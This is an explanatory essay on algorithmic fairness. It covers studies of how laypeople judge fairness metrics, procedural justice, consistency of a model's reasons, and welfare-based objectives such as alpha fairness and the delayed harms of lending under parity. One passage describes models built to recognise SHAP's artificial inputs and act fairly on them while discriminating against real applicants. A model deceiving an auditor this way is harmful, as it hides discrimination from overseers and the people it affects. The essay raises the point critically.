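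In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) asked 480 people to rate the fairness of rankings that awarded eight students scholarships of $1,000 to $8,000. The students belonged to two groups, labelled either black and white or purple and yellow. Participants strongly preferred rankings close to the order of the students' grades. In their comments, some objected to any departure from that order. Others accepted that students' circumstances could justify one, but wanted the school district to explain it.

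The rankings varied in how well they satisfied two versions of statistical parity. One, NDKL, measures whether each group has its proper share of first place, the top two places, the top three and so on, with more weight on the highest places. The other, ARP, compares every pair of students from different groups and counts how often each group's student ranks higher. Suppose one group takes first, second, seventh and eighth place. Each group ranks higher in 8 of the 16 pairs and receives $18,000 in total, so the ranking is perfectly fair by ARP. It is unfair by NDKL because the top two students come from the same group. Participants showed some preference for NDKL, which suggests that equal totals don't satisfy people if one group gets all the best prizes.

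### Favouring a disadvantaged group

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked about the treatment of individuals instead of rates. They told 598 Americans about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interview, and 595 others about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. Depending on the version, the algorithm treated similar people alike, favoured those from historically marginalised groups, or favoured those from historically privileged groups. A fourth version omitted this information.

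In both experiments, participants preferred the algorithm that treated similar people alike, and this preference did not depend on their politics, race or sex. They disagreed about algorithms that favoured marginalised groups. In the hiring experiment, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported such an algorithm. In the bail experiment, the clearest division was by race. White participants rated it about as badly as one that favoured privileged groups, while other participants rated it about as well as one that treated everybody alike.

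This agreement on treating similar people alike doesn't settle whether selection rates should be equal, because people can still disagree about who is really similar.

### Do people understand the metrics?

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether people could apply a criterion after reading a plain explanation of it. They first explained statistical parity to 147 people. In the hiring version, for instance, women's share of the job offers had to equal their share of the applicants. Nine questions followed, such as whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. (It doesn't, as the training programme shows.)

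The average score was 6.2 out of 9. Seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would get 3.5 of those right on average. People who said they used only the stated rule averaged 7.1, while those who said they used their own idea of a fair decision averaged 4.9. Some of the low scorers may therefore have answered with what they thought the manager ought to do, instead of applying the rule.

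A second survey assigned each of 349 people one of four rules: statistical parity, equalized odds, equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates. Participants found the rule about false negatives hardest to understand, and more educated people understood the rules better. Saha and colleagues also found that people who understood a rule less well tended to express less negative feelings about it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a lack of objections may not mean consent. For example, people may not object to parity because they don't realise it can require passing over a stronger applicant.

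### Intent and harm

Other experiments test when people call something discrimination. Philosophers disagree about whether discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's prejudice or because of the harm, and ordinary judgements draw on both. *The Role of Intent and Harm in Judgments of Prejudice and Discrimination* (Swim, Scott and colleagues, 2003) reports four experiments in which people were more likely to call an act discriminatory, and the person who did it prejudiced, when there was intent. When the intent was uncertain, harm influenced how they judged the act, which in turn influenced how they judged the person. They were more cautious about condemning the person than the act.

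According to *Definitional boundaries of discrimination* (2022), people tend to picture discrimination as a white person's racism towards a black person, involving physical or symbolic violence, and they give particular weight to evidence of intent. A score that lowers one group's chances doesn't fit this picture.

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested whether people react differently to discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its first round of screening rated them lower than men. Half read that an algorithm had done the screening, and half that a human-resources specialist had. Among the 770 people in the main analysis, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist. Participants also thought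 the algorithm was less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage.

Bigman and colleagues found no significant difference in the first 240 people, so they enlarged the sample. Adding participants after a non-significant result can produce false positives, but they disclosed this and found the same effect in five further studies of race, age and sex discrimination. The effect was small in the largest of these, which had about 1,500 people in the UK.

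Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, the difference was largest for those who considered themselves most knowledgeable about AI. People also praised a company less for hiring many women when an algorithm was responsible.

The effect is less clear when people judge the company instead of the discriminatory act. In another of the studies, before participants knew of any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that used an algorithm (24) than at one that used a specialist (11). After they learned of the discrimination, outrage rose to 65 and 60, and the difference was not significant. People may therefore find an algorithm's discrimination less outrageous without being less angry at the company that used it.

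Outrage is an unreliable measure of unfairness for a designer, because the rejected women fared equally badly in both versions. If the training programme replaced a biased clerk with software that copied his decisions, complaints might fall even though the outcomes for applicants stayed the same.

### Judgements in practice: a parole experiment

People's decisions may also differ from what they call fair. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people, with equal numbers of black and white men and women, to grant or deny parole to invented candidates. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart describing the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers generated the charts at random and made the recommendations right half the time for every group.

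For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of black and white candidates denied parole, ignoring which group did worse. They did the same for men and women. The average gaps were smallest with the chart.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
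| With AI advice | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the number of decisions doubled from each condition to the next, and gaps of this kind shrink as the number of decisions grows. If someone with no bias tossed a coin for each candidate, with *m* candidates in each group, the average gap would be C(2m, m)/4ᵐ, where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. The last column gives this average for 4, 8 and 16 candidates per group, and the values almost match the gaps by race.

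Daish and colleagues report that they found no significant effect from the unequal numbers in a simulation before the study. That result is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Participants weren't tossing coins, but chance would produce a fall of about this size if neither the advice nor the chart affected bias. A better test would give every condition the same number of decisions.

### Why the studies conflict

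Studies that compare fairness metrics differ on which one people prefer. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), in *Utility on the brain*, summarise two whose findings differ from the Mechanical Turk result. Harrison and colleagues found that a slim majority preferred equal false positive rates in bail decisions. Sengewald and colleagues found that people thought equal opportunity and equalized odds were fairer than statistical parity for deciding whom to interview for a job.

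Some of the conflict probably comes from wording. Asking which algorithm is "more discriminatory" draws attention to groups, while calling an award a merit scholarship draws attention to grades. Kandul and colleagues point out that it also matters whether researchers describe the trade-off between metrics or infer a preference from a series of choices. But the studies also differed in their participants and subject matter, so comparing them can't show how much the wording contributed.

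Srivastava and colleagues tested the effect of stakes more directly by asking people to choose among three algorithms. The first was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, the second for 90% and 92%, and the third for 86% of each. More people favoured overall accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu, and when it influenced jail time than when it influenced bail. The third algorithm is worse than the first for both sexes, so anyone who chose it accepted more errors for everyone in return for equality. People may be willing to do that when an error means two weeks of flu symptoms, but not when it means an undetected cancer.

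The stated cause of a gap is the best-supported explanation, because Tong and colleagues varied it while keeping the participants and scenario the same. Participants rejected a gap when there was no earlier difference, and tended to accept one that matched an earlier difference. The preference for following grades in the scholarship experiment fits this pattern. But a stated cause doesn't always change people's minds. In Lima and colleagues' experiments, some participants first read that employers or courts had long treated certain groups unjustly, and this had no significant effect on their ratings of the algorithms.

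### Should these judgements set the objective?

Srivastava and colleagues argue that people's judgements of fairness should inform the choice of fairness criterion. They reason that algorithms affect people's lives, that no accepted moral principle settles which criterion to use, and that a theory of fairness can do good only if it reflects people's sense of justice. They present their work as descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right. Using it to decide what a system ought to do also requires assuming that people's views have authority over the choice.

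One reason to doubt that premise is misunderstanding. A designer who took the Mechanical Turk result as an instruction would impose parity on the training programme and lose nine expected completions. But the participants had compared only algorithms of equal accuracy, so they had never considered such a loss. Better information may help. In an experiment on job coaching, Kandul and colleagues found that people chose different metrics after guidance on who benefits and who deserves to benefit. But whoever writes the guidance then has some influence over which metric people choose.

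Self-interest is another problem. *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings* (Utz, 2024) notes that people generally reject discriminatory algorithms but sometimes favour themselves when choosing between fairness rules. If the 200 applicants to the training programme knew their bands and voted for whichever rule gave them the best chance of a place, the 110 in the low band would outvote the other 90 and choose a lottery. That would cut expected completions from 72 to 42.

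If people knew only their group, A's 100 members would vote for the original rule and B's 100 for a rule that gave B more places. If they knew neither group nor band, they would have a 45% chance of a place under every rule, but the original rule would give them the best chance of completing the course, 36% compared with 31.5% under parity and 21% under a lottery. This could be a reason to ask people with nothing at stake, but they may know little about how a refusal affects someone, or about flaws in a test they have never taken. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) proposes building a metric from people's judgements, but says a fuller study would have to account for participants' stakes, life experiences, political views and expertise.

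A majority can also be prejudiced, or unaware of what a minority experiences. About two thirds of the participants in Lima and colleagues' experiments were white, and opinion of the bail algorithm divided by race, so the average view mostly reflected white opinion. Carter and Murphy (2015), in *Group-based Differences in Perceptions of Racism*, trace disagreements between black and white Americans partly to different ideas of which attitudes and behaviours count as racism and partly to different standards for measuring progress.

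Giving each race its own vote would not solve this, because people of the same race also disagree. PsyPost's *Is psychology getting race wrong?* describes a study in which people rated tweets for racism. Average ratings differed by race, but a person's race did not reliably predict their ratings.

Experts have interests and prejudices too, so these objections don't show that experts should decide alone. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, propose that a fair system must pass formal checks and also be judged fair by the people subject to its decisions. Requiring both would stop a majority from approving a system that fails the formal checks. But it would also let people block a system because they misunderstand it, or because it ends an advantage they had.

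A designer can avoid some of this by treating people's judgements as evidence and examining their reasons, instead of only counting their votes. If one applicant from B says that half the test is about a hobby popular in A, the programme should check whether that is true, even if the other 199 applicants think the test is fair.

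## Procedural fairness: how the decision is made

The training programme can check a complaint about its test only if applicants know what was on the test and have someone to complain to. An auditor could not tell from the table of bands, admissions and completions whether they do. These are questions of procedural fairness, a term with several meanings. Philosophers use it when they ask whether a good procedure makes its result fair. Psychologists and lawyers use it to mean how a procedure treats people, including whether they can speak and appeal. In machine learning, it usually refers to which inputs a model uses, or whether the model weighs them the same way for every group.

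### When a procedure makes its result fair

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice. He illustrated perfect procedural justice with two people dividing a cake. The fair result is an equal split, and they can guarantee it by having one person cut and the other choose. The cutter expects to get the smaller piece, so she has an incentive to cut evenly.

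A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It again has a standard for the right result, since courts should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no rules of evidence can guarantee that result.

In pure procedural justice, the procedure is the only standard for judging the result. If people enter a fair lottery, whoever wins is entitled to the prize. Rawls adds that the procedure must actually take place. An official can't justify giving the prize to a friend by saying that the friend might have won the draw.

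If places should go to the people who would complete the course, the training programme's rule is imperfect in Rawls's sense, because it admits some people who would not finish and refuses others who would. If all 200 applicants instead have an equal claim to a place, a lottery is fair whatever its result. In a random draw of 90 names, there is about a one-in-eight chance that one group's selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's. An auditor using the four-fifths rule would flag such a draw, although every applicant had the same 45% chance of a place.

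A designer therefore has to decide whether there is a right answer for the procedure to find. Often part of the decision has one. The draw for American diversity visas, for example, does not justify the minimum standard that entrants must meet.

### Being heard

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, describe two explanations of why people care about procedure. One, which they associate with John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's work in the 1970s, is that having a say gives people some control over the result. The other, which E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler developed, is that how an authority treats people shows them whether it respects them. Control alone does not easily explain some of the evidence. Robert Folger found in 1977 that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome,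 and later studies found that a chance to speak made decisions seem fairer even when it came too late to change them.

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules by which people judge whether a procedure is fair. In the training programme, consistency means giving every applicant the same test and marking it in the same way. Bias suppression means keeping prejudiced or self-interested people from marking it, and accuracy means relying on good information. Correctability requires a way to reverse mistakes, such as a second marking. Representativeness means considering the concerns of the people affected, for example when choosing the questions. Ethicality rules out methods that are wrong in themselves, such as reading applicants' private messages.

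Leventhal's list does not include respect, which some researchers treat separately as "interactional justice". *Perceived Fairness of the Machine Learning Development Process* (2025) summarises Lee and colleagues' framework for algorithms, which combines much of this. The framework's components are transparency, people's control over the decision, and principles that include consistency, competence, benevolence and voice.

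In law, several of these ideas are rights. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), a fair trial usually includes timely notice, an impartial judge and a chance for each side to present its case and contest the other's. The right to challenge the judgment is another safeguard, though it is not absolute in every legal system. If a court relies on an AI system's output, the process that produced it must also be transparent and open to challenge.

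The psychological research measures whether people feel that a procedure is fair, which is not enough to show that it is. If people are more content after speaking even when it makes no difference to the decision, an organisation could set up a complaints form that nobody reads, and applicants might rate the procedure as fair until they found out. A right to be heard is worth more than such a form because someone has to consider what the person says.

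### Counting who approves of the inputs

Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed one of the first measures of procedural fairness for machine learning. It asks people which inputs a model may fairly use. As *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) sets out, let *D* be everyone in the survey, and let Dₛ be those who consider input *s* fair to use. For a model that uses a set of inputs *S*, the measure is

PF(S) = |⋂ₛ∈S Dₛ| / |D|,

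which is the share of people who approve of every input in *S*.

Suppose 100 people consider whether the training programme may use a test score and a postal code. If 90 approve of the test score, 50 approve of the postal code and 45 approve of both, a model that uses both inputs gets 0.45. Dropping the postal code raises the measure to 0.90. Adding an input can never raise it, because people then have one more input to object to. A lottery that uses no inputs gets 1.

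Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also proposed two variants based on an input's effects. In one, people judge whether an input would be fair to use if it made the model more accurate, and in the other, whether it would be fair to use if it widened a gap between groups. Someone might accept postal codes in a model that predicts floods but object to a bank using them if that led it to refuse more black applicants.

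The measure requires a survey for each new task, different populations may give different answers, and people may change their minds as they learn more. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*: approving of the inputs doesn't mean approving of how the model uses them. People who approve of using income probably expect a lender to count a higher income in the applicant's favour, but a model could count it against her and score the same on the measure. Inputs that people approve of individually can also act together as a proxy for race.

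### Comparing a model's reasons

Wang, Huang and colleagues instead require that similar people in different groups receive their decisions for similar reasons. A model can violate this requirement even when its decisions are the same. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 1 point, and two applicants from different groups have the same income and debts. The model gives one of them 4 points for income and takes off 1 for debt, but gives the other 3 points and takes off 2. Both get loans, but their totals are 3 and 1, so the second applicant came much closer to being refused. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) use a similar example in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and argue that such a model gives the two groups different incentives.

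To detect this, Wang, Huang and colleagues designed a metric called GPF_FAE, short for group procedural fairness based on feature attribution explanations. A feature attribution explanation breaks down a model's output by how much each input contributed to it. The metric has four steps:

1. Pick 50 people at random from one group and match each with the most similar person in the other group. Then do the same in the other direction, making 100 pairs.
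2. Calculate how much each input raised or lowered the model's output for each person. Wang, Huang and colleagues mainly use a method called SHAP, which considers every order in which the inputs could enter the calculation and averages the change each one makes.
3. Measure how far the two groups' explanations differ, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let S₁₁ and S₂₂ be the average similarity between explanations within each group, and S₁₂ the average similarity between explanations from different groups. Then MMD² = S₁₁ + S₂₂ − 2S₁₂, which is zero if the two sets are identical.
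4. Shuffle the explanations between the groups many times and find how often this produces a discrepancy at least as large as the real one. That proportion, a p-value, is the model's score. The model passes if its score is above 0.05.

Wang, Huang and colleagues tested the metric on one artificial and eight real datasets. For each dataset they built a model that should pass, using inputs only weakly correlated with the protected attribute, and one that should fail, in which the attribute helped one group and hurt the other. The models that should pass scored at least 0.94 on eight datasets, and those that should fail scored at most 0.012 on all nine. On the remaining dataset, a set of German credit records, the model that should pass scored only 0.525. There were only 200 people to match, so many pairs were not very similar. Drawing the pairs from all 1,000 records raised the score to 0.708.

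These were easy cases, since the researchers had built the models to be clearly fair or unfair. They also trained a more ordinary model on the COMPAS data, with race among its inputs, and it passed with an average of 0.619. Its rate of predicting reoffending still differed by 24 percentage points between black defendants and others. Wang, Huang and colleagues present this model as a counterexample to judging models by their inputs, because it used race without clearly favouring either group. But a pass means only that the test did not find a difference among 100 pairs, and with smaller samples the test sometimes missed the bias in models that the researchers had made unfair on purpose. Someone who thinks a court should never consider race could also object to the model.

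The metric can also miss proxies for group membership, which matters for the applicant's complaint. Suppose the programme's software uses only test marks, and half the questions are about the hobby popular in A. An auditor would match people from A and B with the same marks, and the software would get a perfect score because it treats each pair identically. Whenever exact matches exist, a model that does not use group membership passes, whatever it uses instead. The metric can still detect a proxy that differs so much between groups that nobody in one has a close match in the other. In the artificial dataset, where the proxy almost revealed which group a person belonged to, the method identified it every time.

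The result also depends on whether the explanations are accurate. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that SHAP and two other techniques gave very similar scores, but the comparison used logistic regression, a simple type of model that is easy to explain. Popoola and Sheppard cite research in which people deliberately made SHAP give misleading explanations. SHAP feeds a model artificial inputs, so a dishonest developer can build a model that recognises these inputs and behaves fairly on them while discriminating against real applicants. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanations computed after the fact cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Such explanations can still help an honest developer find a problem.

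### A consistent model in an unfair procedure

Two versions of the training programme could use the same test and software. One might let applicants see their marked papers and ask for a review by someone who can change the result. The other might send a one-line refusal from an address that doesn't accept replies. GPF_FAE and the survey about inputs would each score the two versions the same, in GPF_FAE's case because it uses only the model and the applicants' data. Both measures leave out most of what Leventhal, Lind and Tyler meant by a fair procedure. GPF_FAE tests one form of consistency by comparing reasons, but neither measure covers whether an applicant can correct a mistake.

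Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, object that machine learning reduces fairness to comparisons of who gets what. They ran workshops with nine employees of Kiva, a nonprofit that recommends borrowers to small lenders, and asked how people are treated as well as how loans are distributed. For instance, Kiva has to decide how to present borrowers' stories, and a borrower who received her loan could still object that the site had made her look helpless.

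The narrower usage has some merit because a developer can test a model for consistent reasoning but usually can't decide whether an employer will hear appeals. But the name can mislead. A company could truthfully report that its hiring tool had passed a test of "procedural fairness" while giving rejected applicants no way to question the result. Calling the property "consistency of reasons" would avoid this.

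Some machine-learning researchers use the wider idea of procedural fairness. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) studies systems that make repeated choices on behalf of several parties, and defines procedural fairness as giving each party an equal voice. That is closer to what psychologists mean, although voting on a system's choices is different from being able to contest a decision it has made about you.

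### Why removing bias can still seem unfair

An algorithm can be more consistent and less prejudiced than a biased manager, which might make it fairer by Leventhal's rules. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn’t fair*, proposed that people would still object to replacing the manager, because they would expect the algorithm to reduce them to numbers and ignore their circumstances.

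In their first experiment, 199 people read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workers. Participants rated the process 4.21 out of 7 for fairness when an algorithm chose the workers and 4.92 when managers did. They thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did and gave as much weight to measurable ones, such as hours worked, but less weight to qualities such as leadership. This last difference statistically accounted for part of the gap in fairness ratings.

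Newman and colleagues then asked 1,654 employees of a university about a proposed process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Either an algorithm or a human resources team would make the decisions, based on either measurable factors or qualities such as leadership and potential.

Employees rated the algorithm slightly less fair than the team, at 3.35 against 3.52. The type of factor made a somewhat larger difference, with ratings averaging 3.30 for measurable factors and 3.58 for qualities. The objection to reducing people to numbers therefore applied to human decision-makers too. Both effects were small, and only about 16% of the employees the researchers contacted took part.

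In a third experiment, on annual bonuses, people still thought the process less fair when an algorithm set the bonuses, even though staff could adjust them by up to 10%. They preferred staff to make the decision, with the option of consulting an algorithm. Secrecy does not fully explain these judgements, because 197 students who read a detailed description of an employee review that included a video in which employees explained their year still rated it less fair if an algorithm conducted it.

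Participants who read these scenarios were not told that the managers were biased or that the algorithm would remove the bias. Their answers show that people distrust algorithms to judge character and context, but not that people would choose a prejudiced manager over an algorithm that treated groups equally. People may also have been right to doubt what an algorithm could do with a video in 2020. Today's models can interpret much more of what an employee says, so the objection might be weaker now.

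### What job seekers choose

None of these experiments varied accuracy, so they cannot show how much people value a fair procedure compared with an accurate one. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt varied both in an experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. Each participant chose eight times which of two imaginary hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by.

The researchers randomly and independently varied six features of the systems. In some systems the AI decided alone, while in others a human made the final decision after the AI had screened the applicants or made suggestions. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. It could also include any combination of an explanation, an opt-out (human evaluation from the start), an appeal (human review after a rejection) and an independent audit for bias.

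Because the features were independent, the effect of each is the difference between how often participants chose systems with it and how often they chose systems without it. For example, participants chose 57.9% of the systems that offered an appeal and 42.3% of those that didn't, an effect of 0.156. The table gives each effect and how much it changed as the share of wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%.

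| Feature | Effect on the chance of being chosen | Change in effect as errors rose | 90% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | 0.272 | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 |
| Appeal | 0.156 | +0.001 | −0.020 to +0.022 |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | +0.005 | −0.016 to +0.026 |
| Explanation | 0.128 | +0.010 | −0.011 to +0.030 |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | +0.012 | −0.009 to +0.032 |

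Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the chance by 0.285, about as much as involving a human.

The last two columns test whether people value procedure only because it corrects errors. If so, people should value an appeal more in a system that makes many errors than in one that makes few. A small study could easily miss such an increase, so failing to find one would not prove that there was none. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt therefore decided in advance to treat a change of less than 0.05 in either direction as negligible, and checked whether the whole confidence interval for the change fell within that range. It did for the appeal, the opt-out, the explanation and the audit.

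By a rough calculation, the appeal result is far from what error correction would predict. Each percentage point off the rate of wrongful rejections was worth about 0.014. If participants expected appeals to reverse half of all wrongful rejections, appeals would help 5 of every 100 qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and 15 at the highest. The appeal should then have been worth about 0.14 more at the highest error rate than at the lowest, but the measured change was 0.001. If participants instead expected almost no appeals to succeed, the appeal should have been worth almost nothing to them at any error rate.

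However, participants may have expected appeals to work less well in worse systems, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that a system was better than its stated error rate suggested. Either belief could lead someone who cared only about errors to value an appeal about as much whatever the stated error rate. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt acknowledge both possibilities, and say their results are evidence only against a simple version of the error-correction account.

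The result is weaker for the audit than for the appeal. An audit was worth only 0.066 at the lowest error rate, and the interval allows an increase of up to 0.032, which is almost half of that. There is also less reason to expect an audit's value to rise with the overall error rate, because an audit for bias looks for differences between groups.

Human involvement did not pass the test. Participants valued it less at the highest error rate, whereas the error-correction account predicts that they would value it more. The size of this drop depended on the statistical model, and in one version it was not significant. Participants also slightly preferred a human who received the AI's suggestions about every applicant to one who saw only the applicants the AI had passed. Only a human who sees every applicant can correct a wrongful rejection by the AI, yet this preference did not grow as errors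 became more common.

Participants chose between descriptions of systems, and real job seekers may behave differently. Participants could not refuse both systems, and the features required no effort from them, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. They also chose the system they would prefer to face, which may not be the one they considered fairest. For example, someone might want an opt-out because she expects a human to be more lenient with her.

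Employers also can't conclude from receiving many applications that applicants accept their hiring procedure. On a five-point scale, participants averaged 3.24 for their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring, but only 2.85 on whether such employers have the right to make decisions this way.

The features also protect people in different ways. An audit might reveal that a tool disadvantages group B, but it would not give a rejected applicant from B a second hearing. A human reviewer might accept the AI's recommendation without question, or replace a good recommendation with a worse one. The law reflects some of these differences. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of certain recruitment systems, while EU data protection law already gives people a qualified right to contest fully automated decisions and to have a human intervene. New York City requires employers that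 use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but it does not require employers to provide one.

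## Judging a decision rule by its consequences

The training programme could explain every refusal, hear every appeal and admit 45 people from each group, yet do its students no good. Employers might ignore its certificate, or people who drop out might owe a year's fees. The programme would still satisfy statistical parity, which depends only on who gets a place. To judge the outcome morally, we also need to know who ends up better or worse off, and by how much.

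To build an objective from this, a designer puts a value on each possible result for each person, decides how much each person's benefit should count, and chooses the rule with the highest expected total:

maximise Σᵢ wᵢ E(uᵢ),

where uᵢ is what person *i* gains or loses and wᵢ is the weight on it. If a decision has the same costs and benefits for everyone and all the weights are equal, the best rule is the single threshold that Corbett-Davies and Goel generally favour. They accept that wider effects can justify different thresholds, for example when a diverse student body benefits all the students.

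### The weight that parity implies

In the training programme, suppose finishing the course is worth 1 and any other outcome 0. Moving a place from a high-band applicant in A to a low-band applicant in B loses 0.8 expected completions in A and gains 0.2 in B. If a completion in B counts *w* times as much as one in A, the move increases total value only when 0.2*w* > 0.8, or *w* > 4. Parity requires 15 such moves. A designer who imposes parity is acting as though a completion in B were worth at least four in A, though she may never have considered that figure and might reject it if asked.

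Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that for any set of decisions, there are weights under which those decisions would maximise total welfare, and that at the margin these weights are inversely proportional to what each person gains. When decisions are yes or no, a range of weights may fit. For example, the programme's original rule is best for any *w* between 1/4 and 4, so admitting the high band does not commit the programme to valuing the two groups equally.

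The figure of 4 is also based on the assumption that dropping out is neither good nor bad. Some people who drop out may have learned something useful, and others may have wasted money.

| Value of dropping out (finishing = 1) | Expected benefit, high band in A | Expected benefit, low band in B | Weight above which a move pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |
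| −0.1 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 6.5 |
| −0.3 | 0.74 | −0.04 | none |

In the last row, low-band applicants are worse off on average if admitted, so no weight in B's favour can justify the move. The weight needed also depends on whether the test is accurate. If it wrongly put 30 strong applicants from B in the low band, the 70 people there would have an average 46% chance of finishing, and any weight above 1.75 would justify the move.

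A constant weight is still a poor justification for parity. If the weight is below 4, the programme should move no places, and if it is above 4, the programme should move places until B has all 90. At exactly 4, every split between these extremes is equally good. An equal split of 45 each is best only if the weight falls as B gains places or the designer values equal shares for their own sake. Valuing equal shares could justify parity, but it isn't a claim about how much good the places do.

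### Giving priority to the worse off

Group weights are also crude, because they favour a rich applicant from B over a poor one from A. Economists often make the weight depend on how well off each person is instead. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, proposed using formulas of this kind, called social welfare functions, as a general way to define fairness in AI. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, then used one called alpha fairness to assess the parity metrics. It adds up

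Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α),

or Σᵢ log uᵢ when α = 1, where uᵢ is now person *i*'s welfare after the decision. At α = 0 this is just total welfare. As α rises, gains to badly off people count for more. If one person has half as much welfare as another, a small gain to her counts twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2. As α approaches infinity, only the worst-off person matters.

Suppose the training programme uses α = 1 and compares a high-band applicant from A, whose welfare without a place is *a*, with a low-band applicant from B, whose welfare is *b*. A place adds log(1 + 0.8/*a*) for the first and log(1 + 0.2/*b*) for the second, so the applicant from B should get the place only if *b* is less than a quarter of *a*. The designer therefore has to choose α and find out how well off the applicants are.

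Chen and colleagues modelled a protected group that starts worse off than everyone else. In one scenario, its members also tend to gain somewhat less from being selected, as when they are less likely to get the job after an interview. If the employer interviews 60% of all applicants, alpha fairness produces equal selection rates at α = 0.83. At α = 1, a common choice in engineering, it typically produces a higher selection rate for the protected group than for the others, so by that standard parity does too little for the protected group.

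The conclusion changes when being selected can harm people. In another scenario, a third of the protected group would be worse off with a mortgage, because they might fail to repay it and face eviction. If the lender approves 80% of all applicants, parity is not justified at any value of α, since it would mean lending to people the loan would harm.

Chen and colleagues find less support for the other metrics. When the number of people selected equals the number qualified, equal opportunity and predictive parity hold only if the selector picks exactly the qualified people, so the selector cannot consider anything beyond accuracy. When there are far fewer places than qualified people, predictive parity holds almost automatically, because nearly everyone selected is qualified. Equal opportunity is more useful in that case, but it generally corresponds to a lower α than statistical parity.

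These findings assume that the selector takes every qualified member of a group before any unqualified one. The training programme can't do that because its test doesn't show exactly who would finish, so its precision may differ between the two groups.

### Loans that harm the borrower

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows that parity can hurt the people it is meant to help. In the paper's simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if they repay and falls by 150 if they default. Someone with repayment probability *p* can expect a change of 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even when *p* is 0.8. If it maximises profit, it lends only to people who can expect their scores to rise, but it refuses people with *p* between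 two thirds and 0.8, who could also expect to gain.

If the bank must lend to black and white applicants at the same rate, it will choose the common rate that earns it the most. Suppose the last white applicant it approves has a 90% chance of repaying, so that it expects to earn 0.5 on the loan. Because the simulated population is 18% black and 82% white, raising the common rate slightly brings in 82 such white borrowers for every 18 black ones. The bank gains as long as it expects to lose less than 2.28 on each of those black borrowers, so it will lend to black applicants with as little as a 34% chance of repaying, who can expect to lose more than 70 points. Parity is more dangerous for a small minority. If the two groups were the same size, the bank would stop at a 70% chance of repaying, where black borrowers still gain on average.

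Liu and colleagues ran their model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With these profits and losses, parity lowered the average score of the black group, whereas profit maximisation and equal opportunity did not. When they raised the bank's loss on a default to 10 units, the bank became so cautious with everyone that parity no longer lowered the black group's average. Liu and colleagues also prove that equal opportunity can lower scores, and can even give a disadvantaged group fewer loans than a profit-maximising bank would. The group gets fewer loans when the profit-maximising bank already lends to a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in the other.

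The 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and a credit score is a poor measure of how someone's life is going. A borrower who defaults may still have benefited from the loan, for example by spending it on medical treatment. In the model, being refused a loan does no harm. The result also depends on accurate predictions. If the bank underestimates how often black applicants repay, it lends them too little, and parity is more likely to help.

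If the effects of a loan are predictable, the bank could aim at them directly. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the average gain of the disadvantaged group while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. If that limit were loose enough, then among black applicants the bank would lend only to those with at least a two-thirds chance of repaying. On average, the bank would lose half a unit on a loan to someone with a 70% chance, and the borrower would gain 7.5 points.

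### Rides to court

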